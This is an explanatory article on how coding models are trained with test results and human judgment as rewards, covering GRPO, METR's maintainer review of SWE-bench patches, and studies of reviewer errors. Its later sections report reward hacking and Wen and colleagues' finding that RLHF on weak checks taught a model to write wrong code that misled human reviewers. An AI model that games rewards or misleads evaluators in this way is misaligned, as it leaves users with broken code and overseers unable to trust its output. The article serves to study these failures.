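# Practitioner judgment and test results as rewards for AI-written code

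## Passing tests and satisfying a practitioner as rewards for code

Coding models are language models that write and edit software. They gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, this score, called the reward, usually comes from automated tests, which are small programs that call the new code with known inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Tests are fast, repeatable and inexpensive to run. But people who work with code for a living also want it to be easy to read, easy to change a year later, and free of anything they did not ask for. An experienced developer may therefore reject code that passes every test, and may also approve code that fails.

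### How a reward changes a model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes the training loop of a deployed coding model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The training system picks a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the affected codebase. The model then makes several separate attempts. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, is a chain of actions in which the model reads files, searches, runs commands and edits code, leaving the codebase in a changed state. A grader gives each rollout a reward. An update then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actions in better rollouts more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

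"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same task, at least under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token (word fragment) that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets this same advantage. A positive value pushes the token's probability up and a negative value pushes it down.

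If two of eight rollouts pass the tests and earn 1 while the other six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Both passing rollouts have the same advantage, 0.75 / 0.43 or about +1.73, even if one is a clean three-line fix and the other is a tangle of two hundred lines. Each failing rollout has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

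Dividing by the standard deviation matters a good deal once a reward contains anything besides pass or fail. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation measures how much the attempts disagree. It is largest at an even split and zero when all agree. Dividing by it inflates the advantages in lopsided groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one, where the odd one out gets an advantage of about 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for every attempt in an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, and the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO drops the division.

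Cursor also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because of what the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes as a degenerate case: when every rollout is equally correct, tiny differences in behavior get enormous weight. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, and a small bonus for style gives four of them a reward of 1.02 and the other four 1.00. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. That gap is as large as the one between passing and failing in a group where half the rollouts pass.

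### The test reward

A test reward is a training reward calculated by running code against automated tests. It is the main machine-verifiable reward for coding. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends it as the primary signal for fixing reported bugs wherever a project has tests to run.

Training needs tests in huge numbers, and open-source projects already have them. Contributors to these projects propose changes in pull requests, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) may merge a pull request, or accept it into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark in *SWE-bench* from merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. They restored the codebase to its earlier state, added the new tests, and ran them with and without the contributor's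 fix. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. From about 90,000 pull requests, they kept 2,294 tasks.

The model is given the issue and the old code, but not the fix. Its patch has to pass the tests that used to fail, along with a median of 51 further tests per task that check whether older behavior is intact. Under the rule in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a patch that fixes half the bug, or fixes it and breaks something else, counts as a failure.

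The same method now produces training data on a much larger scale. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests. A language model splits each merged change into a fix and its tests, and an AI agent writes a script that must fail on the buggy code and succeed on the fixed code. A detector rejects scripts that only search the source files for the expected text without running any code. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models on tasks from this pipeline, using whether the script passed or failed as the reward.

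This construction confirms only that the tests can distinguish one particular broken version of the code from one particular repaired version. A model's solution is different code from both, and the tests may well give the wrong result for it.

### Practitioner judgment

Practitioner judgment is an experienced developer's assessment of code. It can enter training in several forms.

The form of practitioner judgment closest to real work is the merge decision, in which a maintainer accepts a proposed change or asks for more work on it. A refusal alone doesn't show whether the problem is a hidden bug or a badly named variable. Maintainers have refused roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for one well-known benchmark, so the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer is substantial.

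In a pairwise preference, a developer compares two solutions to the same task and picks the better one. *DeepSeekMath* notes that reward models are usually trained on such comparisons. A reward model learns to predict which output people would prefer, and can then score far more code than any panel of developers could read.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each graded separately, often by a language model. For web pages, whose appearance is hard to check with tests, the Qwen Team broke each task into an average of about 26 checklist items. About 38% of these covered function, and the rest covered content, visual design, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The person who writes the list makes the judgments that a person reading the code would otherwise make.

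Finally, developers react to code as they use it. They may undo it, rephrase their request, or carry on. The Qwen Team had a language model label 535,737 exchanges from senior engineers' daily work with a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied people mostly move on to the next task, so approval is much harder to detect than annoyance.

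### The qualities of code

Developers who call code "good" may mean quite different things by it.

| Quality | What a reviewer asks |
| --- | --- |
| Functional correctness | Does it give the right results? |
| Readability | Can another developer quickly see what it does? |
| Maintainability | Can other people, or other agents, understand and change it later? |
| Style | Does it follow the conventions of the language and the project? |
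| Scope | Does it do what the task asked, and no more? |
| Efficiency | Does it run without wasting time or memory? |
| Security | Could an attacker exploit it? |

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, covers most of these. Its 2023 text also appears as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). The standard lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Correctness falls under functional suitability. Maintainability covers how well people can diagnose faults in a product and modify it without introducing new ones. The closest entry to scope is functional appropriateness, which the standard illustrates with a product that includes the steps a task needs and no others. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026)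 applies the standard to source code and groups naming, structure, documentation and idiomatic style under readability and maintainability.

Ordinary tests cover the first row of the table. Tests could also time the code or check it for security flaws, but those in a typical pull request do neither, and no test of behavior can show whether a variable name is clear. Better models have not closed the gap between passing tests and satisfying a practitioner. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security improved with general capability, but efficiency did not. On SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real repositories, leading agents still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

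### One function, four versions

Suppose a shop needs a Python function that takes a list of customer numbers and returns each number once, in order of first appearance. The project's only test checks that `[3, 1, 3, 2]` becomes `[3, 1, 2]`. Here is a version that passes and that a reviewer would accept:

```python
def unique(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

A Python dictionary holds each key once and keeps keys in the order they arrived, so this does the job in one line. The next version also passes, but most reviewers would send it back:

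```python
def unique(items):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(items)):
        f = False
        for j in range(len(r)):
            if r[j] == items[i]:
                f = True
        if f == False:
            r.append(items[i])
    return r
```

The nested loops give the right answer, but they are tedious to read. They are also slow on a long list, because the function compares every number with all the distinct numbers it has already found.

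This one fails, though a hurried reviewer might well approve it:

```python
def unique(items):
    return list(set(items))
```

It is short and tidy, and it removes duplicates. But a Python set does not preserve order, and the result on the test input is `[1, 2, 3]`.

The last version fails and would not get past a reviewer either:

```python
def unique(items):
    for x in items:
        if items.count(x) > 1:
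            items.remove(x)
    return items
```

The code deletes entries from the list while looping over it, a well-known source of bugs, and it alters the caller's data. The result is `[1, 3, 2]`.

A false positive is a solution that the grader accepts although it is wrong or does not do what was asked. The reviewer who approves the set version has produced one. Tests can produce one too. If the test input had been `[1, 1, 2]`, the set version would have returned `[1, 2]` and passed. A false negative is a valid solution that the grader rejects. A reviewer who learned Python when dictionaries did not guarantee any order might wrongly reject the one-line dictionary version for that reason. The tests would also reject it if they called a helper function that the original author wrote but the task never mentioned.

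The nested loops are neither. The tests are right that the code works, and the reviewer is right that it is poor.

Grading errors in training directly affect the advantage. If one of the two passing rollouts in the group of eight is a false positive, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. *The Verification Horizon* states that false positives reinforce incorrect behavior and false negatives penalize correct behavior. Training can also make a model better at producing false positives. This is one form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

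### Why tests and practitioners disagree

Sometimes the tests are at fault because they are incomplete or require the wrong thing. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had already screened for such defects. In February 2026, it reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. The auditors had picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower, but it would be about 16% even if every other problem were sound. According to a second OpenAI post, such flaws arise because contributors wrote the tests to validate one specific change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. The Qwen Team found tests that required a typographical error in the output. In principle, better tests can remove this kind of disagreement.

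In other cases the practitioner is mistaken or inconsistent. Users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions, so the Qwen Team's labeling scheme records what users said about the assistant's work separately from whether the complaint was fair. The team also found that people grading web pages tended to favor visually impressive pages that didn't work properly, and that a well-designed rubric reduced this tendency and made the graders agree more. More careful review helps in these cases, and asking several reviewers would too.

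Neither remedy helps with the nested loops, where the tests and the reviewer are both right but measure different qualities. More tests of the function's output would only confirm that it works, and a better reviewer would only object more precisely. A refusal to merge could have any of these causes, and without a stated reason, someone has to look at the code again to tell a missed bug from a complaint about style. Where the qualities differ, someone has to decide how much each should count. Masud and colleagues observe that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete and are hard to reduce to a single number, but the GRPO formula requires a single number for each rollout.

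## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, became standard evidence that a model could do real software work. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, showed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests to maintainers of the projects and asked whether they would merge them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

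### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR took patches for these issues from existing runs of five models: an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting patches that maintainers would accept.

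Each patch appeared on GitHub in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and rated its progress toward being mergeable. METR did not reveal who or what had written each patch. METR concedes that the blinding was imperfect because AI code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human patch already in the project.

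METR asked maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. Maintainers were to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This made the reviews more lenient than usual. They also had to work without continuous integration, the automated system that runs tests and style checks on every proposed change, because it no longer worked on such old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. This could make reviews either more lenient or stricter, since a reviewer without a style checker may overlook a formatting slip, or may reject a patch over one that its author would normally have fixed before review.

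Maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, which might have made them harsher or more forgiving over time. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found no sign of either change.

### The human patches as a baseline

A refusal means little if the same reviewers would also refuse good human work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, a random half of those for the 95 issues. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them and refused about 15.

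Most of these disagreements were about minor changes. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. The refusals may also reflect standards that have risen since the original merge, or the missing automated checks. So the 68% measures how well a merge decision holds up across people and years, not how consistent one maintainer is from week to week. Still, as a training reward, a single decision of this kind would have scored about a third of the merged human patches as failures.

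METR's adjustment divides a model's merge rate by this baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests. It counts any patch that fails the tests as rejected.

On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.7 points. These two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If $G$ is the average test score and $M$ the average unadjusted merge rate, both in percent, then

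$$G - M = 34.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad G - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives $M \approx 23$ and $G \approx 58$. Out of 100 attempts, then, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. They refused about six in ten of the passing patches, and the adjustment lowers that to a little over four in ten. METR's "roughly half" is a rounded version of the adjusted figure. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the refusals at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted counts.

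The adjustment treats every refusal of a human patch as noise and assumes that this noise affects AI patches equally. It also depends on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

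The gap between maintainers' judgments and test results also remains under a much more lenient standard. When METR recalculated the results, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, adjusted scores were still about half the test scores. Fussiness over the last few details therefore can't account for most of the gap.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so it is impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or how strict the individual maintainer was.

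### A weak result about progress over time

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models' scores by release date. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean that models were improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not state of the art when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rises faster than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence, and it may be even weaker than that because each trend line is fitted to only five points.

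The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and passed the tests on 63 of the 95 issues. In Vals AI's own later evaluation, Claude Opus 5 passed 98% of the benchmark's tasks that take a person under 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour. METR's merge rates can't be assumed to hold for such models, although newer models still score well below full marks on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code on whether a maintainer would merge it. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR researcher Joel Becker argued that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months.

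### Why the maintainers refused

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. How often they gave each reason varied by model. The table also gives METR's estimate of each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

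| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by merge decisions | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more passes, but also more passing patches that did not fix the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Few extra merges; many failures moved from "fails the tests" to "poor quality" |
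| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

The time horizons are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 is still informative, because Opus 4 got nine more patches past the tests but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. In a training run that used only test results as rewards, the nine extra patches would have counted as clear progress.

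Many of the refused patches did not work, so the gap is not entirely a matter of taste. The Decoder quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. In a forum thread that mustaphah (2026) started about the study, a reader estimated from METR's chart that about a quarter of the passing patches did not solve the intended problem. This is only one person's estimate, but if it is about right, functional errors account for some four in ten of the refusals. Better tests could have caught these errors, but they would not have prevented the refusals for quality.

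*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) also reports broken code that passed tests. The researchers ran agents' patches for Django, a Python web framework, against a second, stronger set of tests. They selected 60 patches that passed the benchmark's tests but failed the stronger ones, and 30 that passed both, then rechecked whether each patch was correct with the help of language-model agents. Of the 60, 52 were wrong. Seven failed only because the stronger tests required a detail of the official fix that the issue never specified, such as a helper's name or the text of a message, and one failed because of a broken test. Three of the 30 patches that passed both sets were also wrong, on inputs that neither set covered. The researchers chose how many patches of each kind to include, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common wrong patches are overall. They do show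 that stronger tests can catch many wrong patches that passed the original tests while rejecting some correct ones.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares passing patches with the original human fixes. About 20% of the passing patches lacked functionality that the human fix included, and more than 10% contained unrelated changes. These functional differences were more common in patches from newer models. Not every difference is an error, because an issue often leaves some behavior unspecified.

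Some reviewer requests can also be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility, and checks them with separate executable tests. Many repairs that passed the ordinary tests violated these requirements. So some practitioner judgments that look subjective from outside are unwritten specifications.

METR published four of its reviews as examples. Maintainers refused two of the patches for quality, one because it didn't fix the issue and one because it broke other code. One refusal was over a comment in the code, and a reader in the forum thread found it so pedantic that they thought it weakened the whole study. Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, complained more broadly to LeadDev that good style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, but pedantic maintainers are pedantic about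 human patches too, and the baseline allows for this. Pedantry would explain the adjusted gap only if maintainers were pickier about AI code, which is possible where they guessed its origin.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor who gets a request for changes usually makes them and resubmits. For this reason, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The study therefore somewhat understates how well agents would do in practice. Its setup is closer to training, where the grader typically scores a rollout once, after the model has finished.

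### Valid patches that the tests reject

For its main figures, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. A maintainer would merge a failing patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%), far below the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and another team checked any flaw they reported. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue asked that pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, take type hints into account. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses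 any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't mention. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in the same function. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other defects.

The two rates differ mainly because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Almost every attempt fails when a test requires an unstated function name, so a problem with such a test is very likely to be in the audited group.

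OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests would reject some valid solution, whether or not a model had written one. METR recorded an error only when a model wrote a working patch, the tests rejected it, and a maintainer merged it. Maintainers merged only about four in ten of the patches that passed, so if they merged one patch that had failed the tests, two or three of the failed patches could easily have worked.

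METR's check was small, too. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a follow-up rather than a random draw, and even a random sample with one error in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The 3.7% rate is therefore poor evidence that the tests are fair to every valid patch. METR's main finding doesn't depend on that fairness, because even if maintainers would merge 19% of all failing patches, the average merge rate would rise by only about eight points and the unadjusted gap would still be about 27 points.

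Epoch AI, the research institute whose benchmark runs METR used, estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed in some way, partly because maintainers had merged the fix behind every task. But a merged fix doesn't show that the tests would accept a different one. Epoch AI's range also looks too low compared with the minimum of about 16% that OpenAI's audit implies.

Flawed tests also favor models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a parameter of that name that Django had added around version 4.1. If so many of the problems have tests that a good solution may fail, the near-perfect scores that Vals AI reports are hard to explain without this kind of recall. Using such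 tests as a training reward would favor solutions that happened to match the original author's choices.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers marked 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

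### An earlier study with harder tasks

METR had tried a smaller version of this comparison in August 2025. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The human-written solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the patches in the 2026 study, and took an average of 1.3 hours.

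The agent passed the human authors' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's own staff, not the maintainers, then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged none of them mergeable. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true merge rate for passing patches were four in ten, as in the later study, all four would still be rejected about one time in eight.

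None of the four passing patches was accepted. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not properly implement the core function. The formatting problems occurred even though the agent's prompt included an instruction to run the project's style checks. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. METR calls these estimates very rough.

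One reviewer examined a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any visible character, such as a family emoji, which may consist of several joined symbols. The human author had written 26 tests, covering emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted from the end. The agent's function passed, and the reviewer found it functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer, repeated type checks that the project didn't need there, and ignored an existing helper that counts visible characters. It also included a branch for text with a count of zero, which can never run because the line above adds one to the count. The reviewer estimated that repairs, including adding the missing tests and documentation, would take 15 minutes.

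Another task called for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. The agent's version also skipped empty positions, unlike the human version. The tests covered neither difference, the instructions did not specify what to return, and the METR reviewer could not say which treatment of empty positions was right. An automatic comparison with the human patch would have flagged both differences.

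The two studies treated missing tests differently, which matters when comparing their results. In the 2025 study, inadequate tests alone were enough reason to reject all four passing patches. In the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to ignore inadequate tests, and they still rejected most of the patches that passed.

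## What practitioners miss when they judge code

METR's maintainers caught broken patches that had passed the tests. But reviewers also let broken code through, and a reward based only on their approval would push a model toward the kinds of flaws they overlook. Someone who reads code without running it can miss an input that crashes it, a security hole, or an algorithm that is fast enough for ten items but far too slow for a million.

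### How often developers pick the better program

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested developers' judgment on pairs of Python programs where one was known to be better. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other failed a test. In 352 pairs, both were correct, but one needed fewer processor instructions. In the other 207, a static analyzer (a program that inspects code without running it) had found a vulnerability in only one program. The developers came from a team of 18, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided.

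A tie counted as half a correct answer, which gave the developers 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Separating the ties from the real choices shows where they went wrong:

| Difference between the programs | Right choice | Wrong choice | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Security | 22.7% | 3.4% | 73.9% |

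The developers mostly saw no difference in security. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time, so a security reward based on their judgments would usually have been missing and only occasionally wrong. An efficiency reward would have been wrong more often, because they nearly always chose, and more than one choice in five favored the slower program. None of them reported low confidence in any category, so asking how sure they were would not have identified the weak judgments.

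The security result depends on trusting the analyzer, which may flag code that nobody could exploit, so some of the ties may have been reasonable. Still, Kadam describes a user study with a similar result. People who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

The best language models of 2024 scored far lower than the developers on correctness (68.9%), but higher on efficiency (81.2%), and they scored 99.5% on security. The developers' scores probably still hold, but the model scores are now out of date.

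Careful judgment is also slow. Each developer took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair, so three developers took 23.4 minutes in total, which would cost about $6 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, judging one pair for each task in SWE-Universe would take about 315,000 hours.

Liu and colleagues also asked the looser question of which of two solutions a developer would use. The three annotators expressed a preference without conflict on only 145 of 309 tasks. METR's maintainers were similarly inconsistent with earlier merge decisions.

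### Training on the checks that people make

Training can make errors like these systematic, because it favors any kind of program that reviewers wrongly approve. Systematic errors matter more than random ones, which partly cancel out over many rollouts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward comes from people's ratings, usually through a reward model.

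The programming experiment used DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was first trained to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,165 of the problems.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The substitute reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The result of the full APPS tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.49.

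The model was trained on a reward from weak tests that resembled a hurried person's checks, with no human approval involved. The experiment is therefore evidence against weak test suites as well as against human approval.

After the model had been trained with reinforcement learning, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs it had written for 250 problems either before or after that training. They did not know which version had written a program. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. Wen and colleagues had started with 20 candidates and dropped half after a trial round in which some cheated or were careless.

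After the training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that passed all the APPS tests barely rose. The students' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, their false positive rate went from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Nine of the ten students made more errors than before, even though the group spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. With so few people, the increase in errors is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

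The students' written explanations help show what changed. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student tried, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its error was easy to find because it was in a short, separate function. The students approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

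Wen and colleagues asked only whether each program was correct. A maintainer could have rejected the tangled program for being tangled, without finding the bug. The experiment leaves out this advantage of broader practitioner judgment.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for passing all the APPS tests. Its correctness improved, and on a subset of 160 problems, false positives increased much less than under the two-test reward. The students also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. So the damage came mainly from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

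### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticize the paper in the main follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and reran part of the paper's other experiment, in which a model answers questions about long stories. The training setup had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was not given the stories. With the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behavior disappeared.

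They found a milder form of the problem in the programming experiment, where roughly a third of the task descriptions were too long for the model's input limit and lost their endings. The model's answers were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the human ratings.

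Cut-off problems probably can't explain the whole programming result, because the version that learned from the full tests presumably had the same limits and misled the students much less. But the limits may well have inflated the effect, and the model was small even by 2024 standards, so the 14-point rise in approval is a poor guide to what would happen with a current model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the evidence for how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

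In their own run of the original model, about 35% of its programs were correct, similar to the figure in the paper. A reviewer who rejected every program unread would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students' error rate was slightly lower than this on the original model and clearly higher on the trained one. By a rough calculation, the students also rejected about a third of the original model's correct programs, so false positives were only some of their errors.

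### What crowds of users prefer

People who choose the answer they like better may respond to qualities other than correctness. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, tried to find out how much one of these qualities, following instructions, matters. They wrote 30 instructions about how code should look or work, each with a program that checks whether a model has followed it. For example, one instruction sets a maximum line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

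They tested 31 models on two sets of tasks, one of everyday programming and one of contest problems. Each model got a score $F$ for solving the tasks and a score $I$ for following a single added instruction. They then compared a mixture of the two,

$$\alpha I + (1 - \alpha) F$$

with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, a public website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. The ratings rest on more than 800,000 votes.

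The mixture of instruction-following and correctness scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. On everyday tasks, the best weight $\alpha$ for instruction following was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. Taken alone, instruction following predicted the rankings better than correctness did on everyday tasks, by more than 0.1, but correctness predicted them better on contest problems.

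A weight of 0.4 depends on how widely each score varies among the 31 models, so it does not mean that instructions make up 40% of what people want. The jump from 0.4 to 0.7 also shows that the data give only a loose estimate of the weight. The voters never saw these tasks or instructions. Models that follow instructions well tend to have high ratings, but this could partly reflect some other strength of the same models.

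The voters were not reliably experts, either. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as coming from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a vote. In that time, a voter can notice that an answer ignored a request but can rarely find a bug that appears on one input in a thousand. The votes are good evidence of what the public likes but weak evidence of what an experienced developer would accept. Zhong and colleagues do mention a platform, Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code snippets. Its rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular tests of correctness.

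Following instructions can also make code less correct. When Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to a prompt, models solved on average about 6% fewer everyday tasks and 7% fewer contest problems than with the original prompt. Training a model only on votes might leave that loss uncorrected if voters noticed the style but missed the bugs.

### Reward models for code

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained several reward models for code. Each one reads a task and a program and outputs a single number, $r$. The standard training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that program $a$ is better than program $b$:

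$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

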